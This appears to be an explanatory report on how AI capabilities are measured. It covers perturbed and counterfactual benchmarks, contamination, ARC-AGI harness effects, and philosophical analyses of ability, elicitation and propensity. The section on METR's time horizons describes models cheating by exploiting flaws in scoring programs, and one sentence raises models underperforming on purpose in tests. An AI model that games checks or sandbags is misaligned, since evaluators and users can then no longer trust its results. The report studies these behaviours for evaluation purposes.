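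The scores also varied from one version of the test to another, which the paper treated as a sign of fragile reasoning. But chance alone makes some variation inevitable. A model that gets 80 percent of such problems right on average will usually score between 72 and 88 on a set of 100. The original problems are also a single set. If their numbers happen to be slightly easier than those the templates produce, every model will do better on them, so agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems.

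Jo and Wilson add a term for the effect of an item's wording, which helps clarify what a drop in score means. They assume that these effects average zero over all the natural ways of asking a question. Benchmarks usually include only one wording of each question, so its effect stays in the score. If that wording is familiar from training, it inflates the score, and the average over many rewordings is a better estimate. But this works only if the changes don't affect the question's true difficulty. For example, 47 + 38 can be replaced with 46 + 37, but not with 4,786 + 3,859, which is harder.

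*GSM-Symbolic* also tested a harsher change, adding an irrelevant detail to problems. In one, models had to work out how many kiwis someone had picked over three days, five of which were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Such additions cut accuracy by up to 65 percent, far more than chance could explain. This looks like a routine of the form "when a number appears, use it", which works on most school problems because they rarely include spare numbers. A more charitable explanation is that the models treated the detail as relevant because it had been included, as pupils often do.

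*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used harder problems. The researchers rewrote each of 279 competition-style problems twice, once so that the original method still worked and once so that it didn't. On the second version, o1-mini's accuracy fell by about 16 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's by about 13. Some of the fall must be due to the new problems being harder for anyone, so the errors are more informative than the totals. Models sometimes applied the original method without checking that it still fitted. In those cases, they had learned a genuine skill but misjudged when to use it.

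These models are all from 2024 or early 2025. The results are useful now mainly as examples of how to design such a test.

### Changing the rules

Column addition works in any number base, but the base determines when to carry. Base 9 has no digit 9, so a column that reaches nine carries 1. To add 47 and 38 in base 9, we first add 7 and 8 to get fifteen, which is one nine and six left over. We write the 6, carry the 1, and add it to 4 and 3 to get 8, so the answer is 86. A system that has only memorised base-10 sums will answer 85.

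In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested models on eleven tasks with altered rules, including addition in base 9, chess with changed rules, a programming language with a different numbering convention and sentences with unusual word order. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at ordinary two-digit addition and much worse in base 9. The researchers asked separate questions to check whether the model had understood each new rule. Its performance on the altered tasks was often still well above chance, so it wasn't merely reciting. They concluded that models rely partly on procedures that transfer to new conditions and partly on ones tied to the usual conditions.

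People who understand addition also find it harder in base 9. They slow down and make mistakes because they have to suppress habits. A fair comparison of AI systems with people would therefore test both on the same altered tasks.

Lewis and Mitchell made that comparison in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They used letter-string analogies, such as "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" They then shuffled the alphabet, printed the new order and asked similar questions. People did about as well as before, but three GPT models did much worse.

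Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. To find the next letter, a model has to count positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models of the time did badly. GPT-4 could solve the altered problems when the researchers let it write and run code. The code could do the counting, but the model still had to work out what to count, so this is reasonable evidence that counting caused much of the failure. Whatever one concludes about analogy, GPT-4 had a narrower capability without code than with it.

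### Making the problem longer

If a system has learned the carrying procedure for addition, it should be able to add 20-digit numbers, perhaps with an occasional mistake. Testers can check whether it has learned a procedure by giving it longer problems that follow the same rules.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, used four puzzles of increasing size to test whether models had a general ability or only a learned routine. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Reasoning models beat ordinary models on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both found almost no correct solutions. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also wrote less. Giving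 them the algorithm didn't help much.

A longer puzzle gives a model more chances to make a mistake. The Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes at least 1,023 moves. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9 percent of the time, with independent errors, would complete it in only about 36 percent of attempts. At 99.99 percent, it would succeed in about 90 percent. Reducing the error rate per move from 0.1 to 0.01 percent can therefore look like the difference between lacking an ability and having it.

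Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), found more basic problems. Some solutions were too long for the models' output limits, and some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Models that failed to list every move could write a short program that would print them. However, the program appears in many textbooks, so models may be able to write it from memory, which weakens this last point.

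A later retest, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), settled part of the dispute. Given only solvable river-crossing puzzles, models handled instances with more than 100 pairs of travellers. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at around eight disks even when they gave their moves in stages, so output limits couldn't fully explain the difficulty.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used a small model to solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They had the model propose each move separately several times, and accepted a move once it led the alternatives by enough votes. The result shows how far a system can extend a routine by catching errors. It isn't evidence that the model could work out a strategy, because the researchers supplied one. The length of a task is therefore a good test of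 whether a procedure is reliable, but a poor test of general ability.

### Using fresh items

The simplest way to prevent a system from reciting an answer is to use a question it can't have seen. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on more than a thousand new problems of similar style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little sign of a drop. Models with larger drops also tended to assign higher probabilities to the text of the GSM8K problems, as one would expect if they had trained on it.

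Contamination is harder to avoid in programming, because good test problems come from public projects. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bug reports, each with tests that a correct fix should pass. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after programmers had checked the problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the set and recommended against using it.

The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. For certain tasks, they could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem that they should not have known. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and judged that at least 59.4 percent of them (about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. A programmer who always wrote correct fixes could therefore score as low as 84 percent, while a model that remembered the original fixes could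 score higher.

So a single benchmark can both understate and overstate a skill. The audit doesn't show how much of a model's score came from memory, because a model that saw a fix in training may also be able to work it out. OpenAI competes on these scores, but its evidence counted against its own earlier results as well as its rivals'.

Comparing a model's results on problems published before and after its training cutoff gives a more direct estimate, provided that the later problems are equally difficult. But using new problems only rules out memorised answers. A model can use a memorised carrying routine to solve a two-digit sum whose exact text may never have appeared in its training data, so ruling out a memorised method requires an unfamiliar kind of problem.

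### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that performance at any particular task is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can achieve it by writing the solution into the program or training the program on enough examples.

He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills. Leaving out the technical weights, his formula averages the following quantity over many tasks:

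skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is what the system has before it starts learning. Generalising is difficult when the test situations differ greatly from those the system learned from. Suppose two systems both reach 95 percent accuracy at base-9 addition, one after ten worked examples and the other after a million. Their skill is equal, but if they started with the same knowledge, the first learned far more efficiently.

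Nobody can calculate the full formula for a real system, because it measures information by the length of the shortest program that could produce it, which is generally impossible to compute. With language models, it is also unclear how to count pretraining. If all of it counts as experience, even a model that learns base 9 from one example looks inefficient. Counting it as prior knowledge doesn't solve this, because the formula divides by prior knowledge too. To deal with this, Chollet's tests use tasks on which extensive experience shouldn't help much.

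This report counts a trait as an ability if it predicts success on new tasks, even if the system needed a trillion words of training to develop it. Chollet would give the system less credit because it needed so much training.

### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Chollet published the definition along with a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each problem has its own hidden rule and shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which that rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to apply the rule to a new grid. The rules draw on ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, which Chollet considered common to all people.

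Language models did poorly on the test for about five years. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much computing. That version had trained on three-quarters of the public training problems. By 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had verified a score of 98 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per problem.

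ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used rules that interact or depend on context. At first, the best models scored in the low single digits. Google reported a verified score of 77.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with turn-based games that have no instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all the games. The best models scored below 1 percent at release. In September, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent.

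Both numbers come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and cover the same unpublished games, but they were measured with different harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compresses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

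| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra's result depended heavily on how much it reasoned, though oddly it did better with no reasoning than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. Most likely, Astra could usually work out the rules but lost too much of what it had learned when it had to rely on its own notes.

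ARC Prize says that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, which the foundation believes a future general intelligence should be able to succeed with. The Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The Standard result is better for comparing models, but the Provider Adapter seems a fairer test of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, since few people would do well at a game if they forgot everything but their notes after each move.

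Many reports compared scores from different harnesses. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that it too had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored using the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent using the Standard harness, which is still a very large increase.

Strands Agents, which makes software for running agents, claims an even larger effect for a different model. It reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with the Strands harness, compared with 30.16 percent officially. The company was testing its own product, so its result deserves less weight than ARC Prize's results, and it isn't comparable with them unless both used the same hidden games.

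### Whether Astra learned as efficiently as people

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer than its predecessors to measuring efficiency in Chollet's sense, because it counts the actions a player takes. About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch, and ARC Prize took the median number of actions for each level among those who completed it. Astra, run with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

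The foundation found that once leading models had learned the mechanics, they generally played about as efficiently as people do. It had expected even a successful AI to need far more exploration than a person.

The comparison slightly favours Astra. People were paid $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed, so they had a reason to finish but little reason to save actions. They also had no scratch pad, while Astra could write notes. But the human baseline leaves out people who failed a level, which makes it harder to beat.

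In its notes, Astra invented a compact notation for each game, recording, for example, the player's position, the direction it was facing and the sequence of moves that would solve a level. In a separate test with a tool for running code, it built a maze solver for one game, then added modules for combat and for predicting the movements of guards. Recall of stored solutions can't easily explain this behaviour, but Astra could have been using a very general routine for exploring games that it had practised many times.

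The action count can't distinguish a learned routine from a general ability, because it covers only what happens inside the game, not how many similar games the model was trained on. By Chollet's definition, a model that used half as many actions as a person would be less impressive if it had practised on a million games than if it had practised on none. ARC Prize is also cautious because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. The foundation states that it is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

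### People also fail altered problems

Failing an altered problem doesn't prove that a system lacks a general ability, because by that standard people would lack one too. The classic example is a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. Griggs and Cox (1982) found that nobody in their sample solved it when the rule was about letters and numbers, but almost three-quarters solved a version with the same logic about the legal age for drinking beer.

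People evidently reason with routines tied to familiar content too, so a drop in a model's score doesn't by itself show that the model is merely reciting. Many of the studies above have no human group to compare the model with.

But the size of the drop still matters. In Lewis and Mitchell's study, people coped with the shuffled alphabet far better than the models did. It also matters whether the test-taker recovers. Faloon's score fell when the digits stopped resembling race times, but he found two ways around the problem within the same session. An adult who knows how carrying works may get the first few sums in base 9 wrong, then notice why and stop making the mistake. Testers rarely give models the chance to recover like this. If they gave models several items in a row, with feedback, they could measure how quickly the score recovers as well as how far it falls.

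### Whether enough routines amount to an ability

A more fundamental reply is that the distinction may not matter. A system with a routine for every task it will ever be given would perform as well as one with a general ability. Such a system would be good enough for an office that needs sums added.

A system that relies on learned routines can struggle with tasks they don't cover. Suppose a system has a reliable routine for 99 percent of the steps in a certain kind of work. If a project has 50 independent steps, the chance that the system has a routine for all of them is only about 61 percent. The uncovered steps may also matter most, since people need help with unusual situations. Hernández-Orallo adds that work keeps changing. He argues that AI will need general abilities to have an economic advantage over human labour, because they let a system learn new tasks without someone preparing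 it for each one.

Routines can also be combined. Someone who can add in base 10 and divide by nine with a remainder can add in base 9, if they see how to put the two together. With enough small routines and a good way of choosing between them, a system could handle many tasks that nobody prepared it for. It would then be odd to deny that it has an ability. Thomson's model of human intelligence, in which each test samples many small mental elements, suggests that people may work in a similar way.

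To tell a learned routine from a general ability, a test should examine how a system chooses and combines procedures. The results from *MATH-Perturb* suggest looking at the choice of method, because the models failed partly by using good methods on problems where those methods did not apply. A tester could first check that a system can carry out each of two procedures, then give it a problem that requires both in a way it is unlikely to have practised.

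### When developers train for the test

A test of how well models handle new problems works only while the problems are new to them. Models took about five years to beat ARC-AGI-1, roughly one year to beat ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months to beat ARC-AGI-3. They improved greatly over that period, but developers also knew what kind of problems to expect. Developers could train models on the public problems and generate large numbers of similar ones.

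There is some direct evidence that the tests had entered training. ARC Prize reported in its analysis of the 2025 competition that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colours for the numbers in ARC problems while reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had apparently recognised the format, which could help even if it had never seen the hidden problems, because knowing what kinds of rule to expect makes a puzzle much easier.

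Hidden items still prevent some overfitting. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), one prize-winning entrant reported that results on the public games weren't a reliable guide to the leaderboard. That entry scored highest with all the extra machinery its author had built switched off. But hidden games protect only against training on those particular games, not against training on the whole genre.

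Whether such training is a problem depends on what it improves. If a developer trains a model on thousands of invented games and the model gets better only at similar games, the result is near transfer, and a higher score is weak evidence of greater general ability. If the model also gets better at learning unfamiliar software or laboratory procedures, the training has improved a general ability, even though the developer was aiming at the test.

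The score on the original test doesn't show whether a model has learned a routine or gained a general ability, just as Faloon's recall of 79 digits didn't show which he had. The researchers found out by testing him with letters. A comparable check for a model like Astra would use an interactive task unlike any published benchmark. An outside evaluator would test the model before and after the developer trains it on ARC-style games, using different but equally difficult versions of the task. The evaluator would have to keep the task secret until the second test and would need a new one for each generation of models.

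## What it means to have a capability

Keeping a fresh task secret for every generation of models takes a lot of work, and many people who use AI systems or worry about them only want to know whether a system would succeed at a particular job if somebody gave it that job. This is a question about capability, and answering it requires some care with the words "would" and "if".

In *Ethics* (1912), the philosopher G. E. Moore suggested that "she could have done it" means roughly "she would have done it if she had chosen to". Later philosophers replaced choosing with trying. The Conditional Analysis of Model Abilities (CAMA), a recent account in the philosophy of machine learning, applies the idea to AI models. Roughly, a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries to do X. This report's definition is similar, except that the tester has to state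 the conditions, whereas CAMA only requires that such conditions exist.

### Adding two-digit numbers

To test whether a model can add two-digit numbers, a tester first has to decide what counts as adding them. She needs queries, such as 47 + 38, and a success condition, normally that the answer equals the sum. She could also set a condition on how the model computes the answer. If she required it to carry digits, Claude 3.5 Haiku would fail despite answering 85, because it instead combines an estimate of the sum with its last digit.

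The tester has to turn a query, such as a pair of numbers to add, into an input by putting it into words. "What is 47 + 38?" is one possible wording. The wording is a background condition, like the lighting during an eye test. Other background conditions include the settings for choosing among possible answers, any hidden instructions, and the tools available.

CAMA requires reliable success because a model can succeed once by chance. A program that ignored its input and produced random text would occasionally answer a sum correctly, but that wouldn't mean it could add. How reliable a model has to be depends on the task. An accountant would want almost every sum to be right, but a model that gave working instructions for a weapon once in a hundred attempts might already be too dangerous.

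A model can also fail at something it is capable of. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a person's mind equips them to do, from performance, which is what they do on a given occasion. Someone who can add may still get a sum wrong in a noisy room. Similarly, a confusing prompt can lower a model's performance without changing its competence.

Even reliable success can be a coincidence. Suppose a prompt tells a model to reply "85" to everything and then asks for 47 + 38. The reply will be right every time, but only because the number the model was told to repeat happens to be the answer. Similarly, a model may answer benchmark questions correctly only because it has memorised the answers. CAMA handles such cases by requiring the model to be trying to do the task.

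### What trying means for a machine

Under CAMA, which doesn't assume that models have intentions, an output counts as an attempt at addition if adding is the goal that best explains it. A tester can check this by changing the input. Replacing 47 with 48 should change the answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 47 and 38" should not. The model told to repeat 85 would fail the first check. A model told to name a random number between 80 and 90 would fail the second, even if its original answer happened to be 85.

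An attempt doesn't have to be correct. A model that never carries will answer 75 to 47 + 38 and 76 to 48 + 38, however the tester words the questions, so it passes both checks. A tester could describe the model as trying to add and failing, or as succeeding at a different task, adding without carrying. The second description explains its answers even better. This is a weakness in the account, because any consistent mistake is also a perfect performance of some other task. A generous tester could therefore dismiss every error as a non-attempt and credit the model with almost any capability.

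The best protection is to decide in advance what will count as an attempt, as CAMA's testing procedure requires. The tester then discards the non-attempts and calculates the success rate among the rest. Suppose she sets 1,000 sums, discards 200 replies, and finds that 760 of the other 800 are correct. The model succeeds in 95 percent of its attempts but on only 76 percent of all the sums, and readers need both figures. If she discarded 990 replies and the other ten were all correct, the true success rate could still be about 74 percent.

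The check is also hard to apply to translation, where almost any change to the input changes the correct output, so a tester can't easily find changes that shouldn't affect the output. And because it measures only behaviour, it can't distinguish between two processes that always give the same answers.

### Where the model ends and its conditions begin

Under CAMA, a language model is its architecture and trained parameters, which together score every possible next fragment of a text. Hidden instructions, filters, tools and the method of choosing a fragment all count as background. This boundary is a convention, and evaluators who always keep some software the same may as well treat it as part of the model. If the software around the model is elaborate enough, it makes more sense to speak of a new system. A boundary that is too narrow can hide capabilities. For example, Meertens, Lee and Deroy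 (2026) point out in *Just aware enough* that testing individual drones reveals little about what a swarm can do.

A clear boundary around the system being tested also helps with an ambiguity in the word "can". A good swimmer tied to a chair keeps what philosophers call the generic ability to swim, but lacks the specific ability to swim right now. If a perfect filter blocked all the bomb-making instructions a model produced, the model would keep the generic capability to write them, but the product as sold would lack the specific one. A thief who copied the model without the filter would have a system that could write the instructions. A system can also have a specific capability without the generic one. For example, a model that has memorised every sum it will ever meet in a particular shop can do the shop's sums, even if it can't add in general.

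"The model can do X" is also a different claim from "a person can do X using the model". A model might be unable to write a working virus alone but still give a novice programmer enough help to write one. Or it may be able to do something that its users can't get out of it. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that gave descriptions of medical problems to 1,298 members of the public. Language models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases, but people using the same models did so in less than 34.5 percent, no better than a control group that used other sources such as web searches. To support a claim about what people can do with a model, testers therefore need to study people, preferably by comparing those who have the model with those who don't.

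### Objections to the conditional analysis

Philosophers have criticised conditional analyses of human ability for decades. On these analyses, being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. Some of the objections also apply to machines. In *Cans without Ifs* (1968), Keith Lehrer described someone so averse to red sweets that he can't bring himself to try to take one. He would succeed if he tried, so the conditional is true, yet he seems unable to take one. Similarly, developers could train a model so thoroughly to refuse a request that no prompt ever produces an attempt.

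To handle such cases, *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2017) requires that a suitable action be "practically available" to the person. Critics reply that this is circular, because explaining what somebody can try to do is no easier than explaining what they can do. This is less of a problem for a language model, because evaluators can use its output probabilities to find how likely an attempt is without first deciding what the model can do. That likelihood also matters in practice, because if a model attempts a harmful task once in a million requests, a service that receives ten million such requests can expect about ten attempts.

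A related objection is that people may need different conditions to exercise the same ability. One actor might be able to learn a speech only while pacing about, and another only while sitting in silence. Both can learn speeches, but there are no normal conditions under which to compare them. The same problem arises with AI models, which respond differently to the same prompt. CAMA addresses it by testing each model under the conditions that suit it best, as long as those conditions don't give away the answers.

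The alternative to judging a model by its performance under the best conditions is to average over rewordings, as Jo and Wilson propose. Suppose a model always gets sums right when they are written in numerals, but only 40 percent of the time when they are written in words. If the two forms are equally common, its average is 70 percent, while its score under the best conditions is 100 percent. The average is more useful for predicting what ordinary users will experience, and the best score for predicting what a determined attacker could achieve by trying many prompts.

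Analyses based on trying are also hard to apply to things that can't try, such as a lift that can carry a tonne. CAMA avoids this problem because it depends only on what best explains an output. *Agents' Abilities* (Jaster, 2020) instead defines an ability as success across a sufficient proportion of possible situations, which also covers things people do without intending to, such as digesting food. Proportions come in degrees, so this definition makes it easy to say that one model is better at addition than another. It is hard to decide which situations to include, and testers face the same difficulty when they choose items for a benchmark.

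Some objections hardly matter for machines. For example, a tennis player may play worse by trying too hard, but "trying" in CAMA involves no effort or self-consciousness that could harm performance.

### Why a failed test is weak evidence

A tester can show that a model has a capability by finding one set of conditions under which it succeeds reliably and not by coincidence. Failure under one set of conditions doesn't show that the model lacks the capability, because it might succeed under others. Measuring a capability therefore includes elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's best performance. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, has two scores on ARC-AGI-3, which came from different harnesses.

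A failed test is stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability when the elicitation is better. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a capability, and that a model without it would never pass. If her methods would elicit the capability 60 percent of the time when the model has it, a failed test lowers the probability that the model has it from 50 to 29 percent. If they would elicit it 95 percent of the time, the probability falls to 5 percent.

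Experiments show that ordinary prompting can miss much of what a model can do. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of two variants of one model, only one of which showed a behaviour such as step-by-step reasoning. They adapted the difference to another model and added it to that model's activity as it answered. This raised the accuracy of Qwen1.5-7B, a small model, from 8.0 to 20.1 percent on a set of mathematics problems without changing its parameters. A version that its developers had trained further to follow instructions scored 18.2 percent when prompted to reason step by step.

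Balasubramanian and colleagues distinguish latent capabilities, which can be brought out by prompts or interventions like this one, from absent ones, which require training. Under CAMA, the small model's hidden competence was a capability all along, to the extent that it was reliable. An accuracy of 20 percent doesn't show that the model could reliably do such mathematics, though it might have been reliable on some easier kinds of problem.

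Further training is a stronger way to elicit a capability, but it could also create one. If a model adds correctly after training on 20 sums, it could probably already add and only needed to learn what the tester wanted. If it needs 100,000 sums, the training may have taught it to add. To help tell these cases apart, a tester can train a second model, known to be poor at arithmetic, on the same 20 sums. If the second model also learns to add, some of the capability must come from the examples.

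A model might also underperform deliberately during a test, in which case its failures would say little about what it can do.

A report that a model failed a task is most useful when it describes the prompts, tools, attempts and further training that the tester used, and whether the score was still rising when testing stopped. For example, others can build on a report that a model failed to add with ten prompts and no calculator, but that test doesn't show that the model can't add.

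### Whether reinforcement learning adds capability

Researchers disagree about whether some kinds of training give models new capabilities or only bring out existing ones. One such kind is reinforcement learning with automatic checks, in which a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. Models trained this way do much better at mathematics and programming. Yue, Chen and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) that the training mostly makes models more likely to produce solutions they could already produce occasionally.

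Their main evidence was a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a tester collects n answers and c of them are correct, the estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen answers are wrong. With ten answers, two of them correct, pass@1 is 20 percent and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53 percent.

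Reinforcement learning can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k for large k. Suppose a base model, before this training, solves each problem in a set 10 percent of the time. After training, it solves half the problems 80 percent of the time and never solves the others. Its pass@1 has risen from 10 to 40 percent, but its pass@64 has fallen from 99.9 to 50 percent. Yue and colleagues found less extreme versions of this pattern across several families of models. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds.

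A high pass@k doesn't necessarily reflect competence, because a model can guess the right answer. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition often used as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64 percent chance of solving a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues made this kind of objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). When they required both the reasoning and the answer to be correct, the trained model in their main comparison stayed ahead of the base model even with many attempts. But they relied on another language model to judge the reasoning. Yue and colleagues had also checked some hard problems by hand and found valid reasoning among the base models' solutions, so guessing can't explain the whole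 pattern.

Other replies looked for cases where training did produce something new. *ProRL* (2025) trained a small model for much longer than usual on a wide range of problems, and reported success on some tasks that the base model had failed in every attempt. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) taught a model simple operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it to combine two at a time. The model could then combine more than two, which suggests it had learned a general way of combining them.

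Balasubramanian and colleagues favor the view that training mainly brings out capabilities a model already has. Their intervention raised the mathematics score of one base model, Qwen3-14B, from 61.1 to 71.3 percent, while the version its developer had trained further scored 67.8 percent. The intervention evidently provided much of the benefit of that training without the training itself. But it drew on a smaller model that had received such training, so the comparison doesn't show that the base model could have improved as much unaided.

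Part of the disagreement comes from leaving the conditions of a capability unstated. If a user gets one attempt and can't check the answer, a base model that succeeds 10 percent of the time lacks the capability, and training that raises this to 80 percent adds it. If a program can check every answer, as tests often can for computer code, the base model and the checker together almost always produce a correct answer within 64 attempts, even without that training. The remaining disagreement is about problems that a base model can't solve in any practical number of attempts. The two experiments that tested for new abilities suggest that reinforcement learning can help with these problems, while Yue and colleagues' results suggest that in early 2025 it usually didn't.

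### One model with three time horizons

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by the time skilled people need to do it. This estimate, called the time horizon, was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated. Cheating here means getting a passing score illegitimately, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, instead of doing the task.

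Counting runs in which a model cheats as failures gives the lowest estimate, counting them as successes gives the highest, and discarding them gives an estimate in between. Suppose that in 100 runs at tasks of a certain length, a model succeeds honestly 30 times, fails honestly 10 times and cheats 60 times. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 90 percent if it counts as success, and 75 percent if the tester discards the runs with cheating.

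By CAMA's standard, a cheating run is not an attempt at the intended task, so the tester should discard it. But a model may cheat mainly on tasks it finds hard. If so, the remaining tasks are unusually easy for it, and 75 percent is too high. The tester wants to know how the model would have done if it had made an honest attempt every time. In the example, its success rate could be anywhere from 30 percent, if honest attempts would have failed in all 60 cheating runs, to 90 percent, if they would all have succeeded. Removing the loophole and running the tasks again is better than any choice of scoring.

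Whether to count a run in which the model cheats as a success depends on the claim the test is meant to support. An employer who wants working software gains nothing from a model that tricks the scoring program. Someone assessing the risk of a cyberattack may want to know whether the model can achieve a goal by any means, in which case finding an unintended way to succeed is part of the capability. In either case, evaluators should report the share of runs with cheating separately, because it describes what the model tends to do.

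METR's two larger estimates are also uncertain because METR has too few long tasks to reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a limit it had already warned about.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Two models with the same capability can differ greatly in their propensity, or tendency, to use it. Suppose both succeed in 90 percent of their attempts at a harmful task, but one attempts it in half of all requests and the other in one request out of a thousand. The first then causes harm in 45 percent of requests and the second in 0.09 percent. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly changes how often it attempts them. Fairly little further training can usually undo the refusals, so the capability must still be there.

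*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) aims to measure propensities as precisely as psychologists measure abilities. It points out that more of an ability always helps, while a propensity can be too strong or too weak. One test item offers $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30, or a 1 percent chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the middle option is best. An overly cautious model will take the $10, and a reckless one will gamble on the $500.

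Their formula gives each item an "ideal band" with a lower and an upper limit. It multiplies two of the curves used in item response theory:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − lower)) × σ(a(upper − θ))

Here θ is the model's propensity, σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), a is the slope as before, and A adjusts the result so that success is certain in the middle of the band. For the gambling item, the band runs from −3 to 1 on a scale of caution. With the recommended adjustments and a basic slope of 1, a model at −1 always succeeds, a model at 1 succeeds about 54 percent of the time, and a model at 3 succeeds about 4 percent of the time. If the upper limit is infinite, so that a model can never have too much of the trait, the formula becomes the ordinary one for what this report calls an ability.

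The researchers tested 12 models on risk-taking, introversion, willingness to answer without knowing, and a deliberately trivial preference for red over blue. They used instructions to push each model towards one extreme or the other, and the measured propensity usually matched the instructions closely. Without such instructions, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for caution, close to the reckless end. A model that chose badly because of one of these tendencies may still have had the capability to choose well, since a sentence or two in the prompt could shift the tendency.

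Including propensities also improved predictions of success, but only slightly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a program to predict which of 360 questions each model would get right. Half of the questions were unanswerable from the text provided. They scored the program by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so random predictions would score 0.5. When the program was given the abilities each question demanded, its score averaged about 0.68. Adding how much each question encouraged guessing raised the average to about 0.69.

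On six existing tests not designed to measure propensities, the gain was negligible when the program had trained on questions from the same tests. When the program predicted results on a test it had not trained on, the gain was 0.019, and 10 of the 12 models showed an improvement. These effects are small, but most of the questions had a single correct answer, so propensities had little opportunity to affect the responses. The researchers expect propensities to matter more in long tasks where a model acts independently.

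### How European law uses the terms

The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines a general-purpose AI model partly as one that is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". It sets stricter rules for models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. It doesn't define "capability" itself. The emphasis on generality resembles this report's idea of an ability. The word "recorded", however, suggests observed performance, which depends on how hard testers tried to elicit it. The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so a model can fall under the stricter rules before anyone tests it.

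The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, draws finer distinctions. Its chapter on safety and security lists capabilities, propensities and "affordances", such as access to tools, as separate sources of risk. The capabilities range from carrying out cyberattacks to planning and learning new tasks, so they include some of what this report calls abilities. The propensities include a tendency to make things up and a lack of reliable performance. CAMA treats reliability as part of having a capability, so by its standard a model that gets 60 percent of two-digit sums right would lack the capability to add. Under the code, one could say that the model has the capability but tends to be unreliable.

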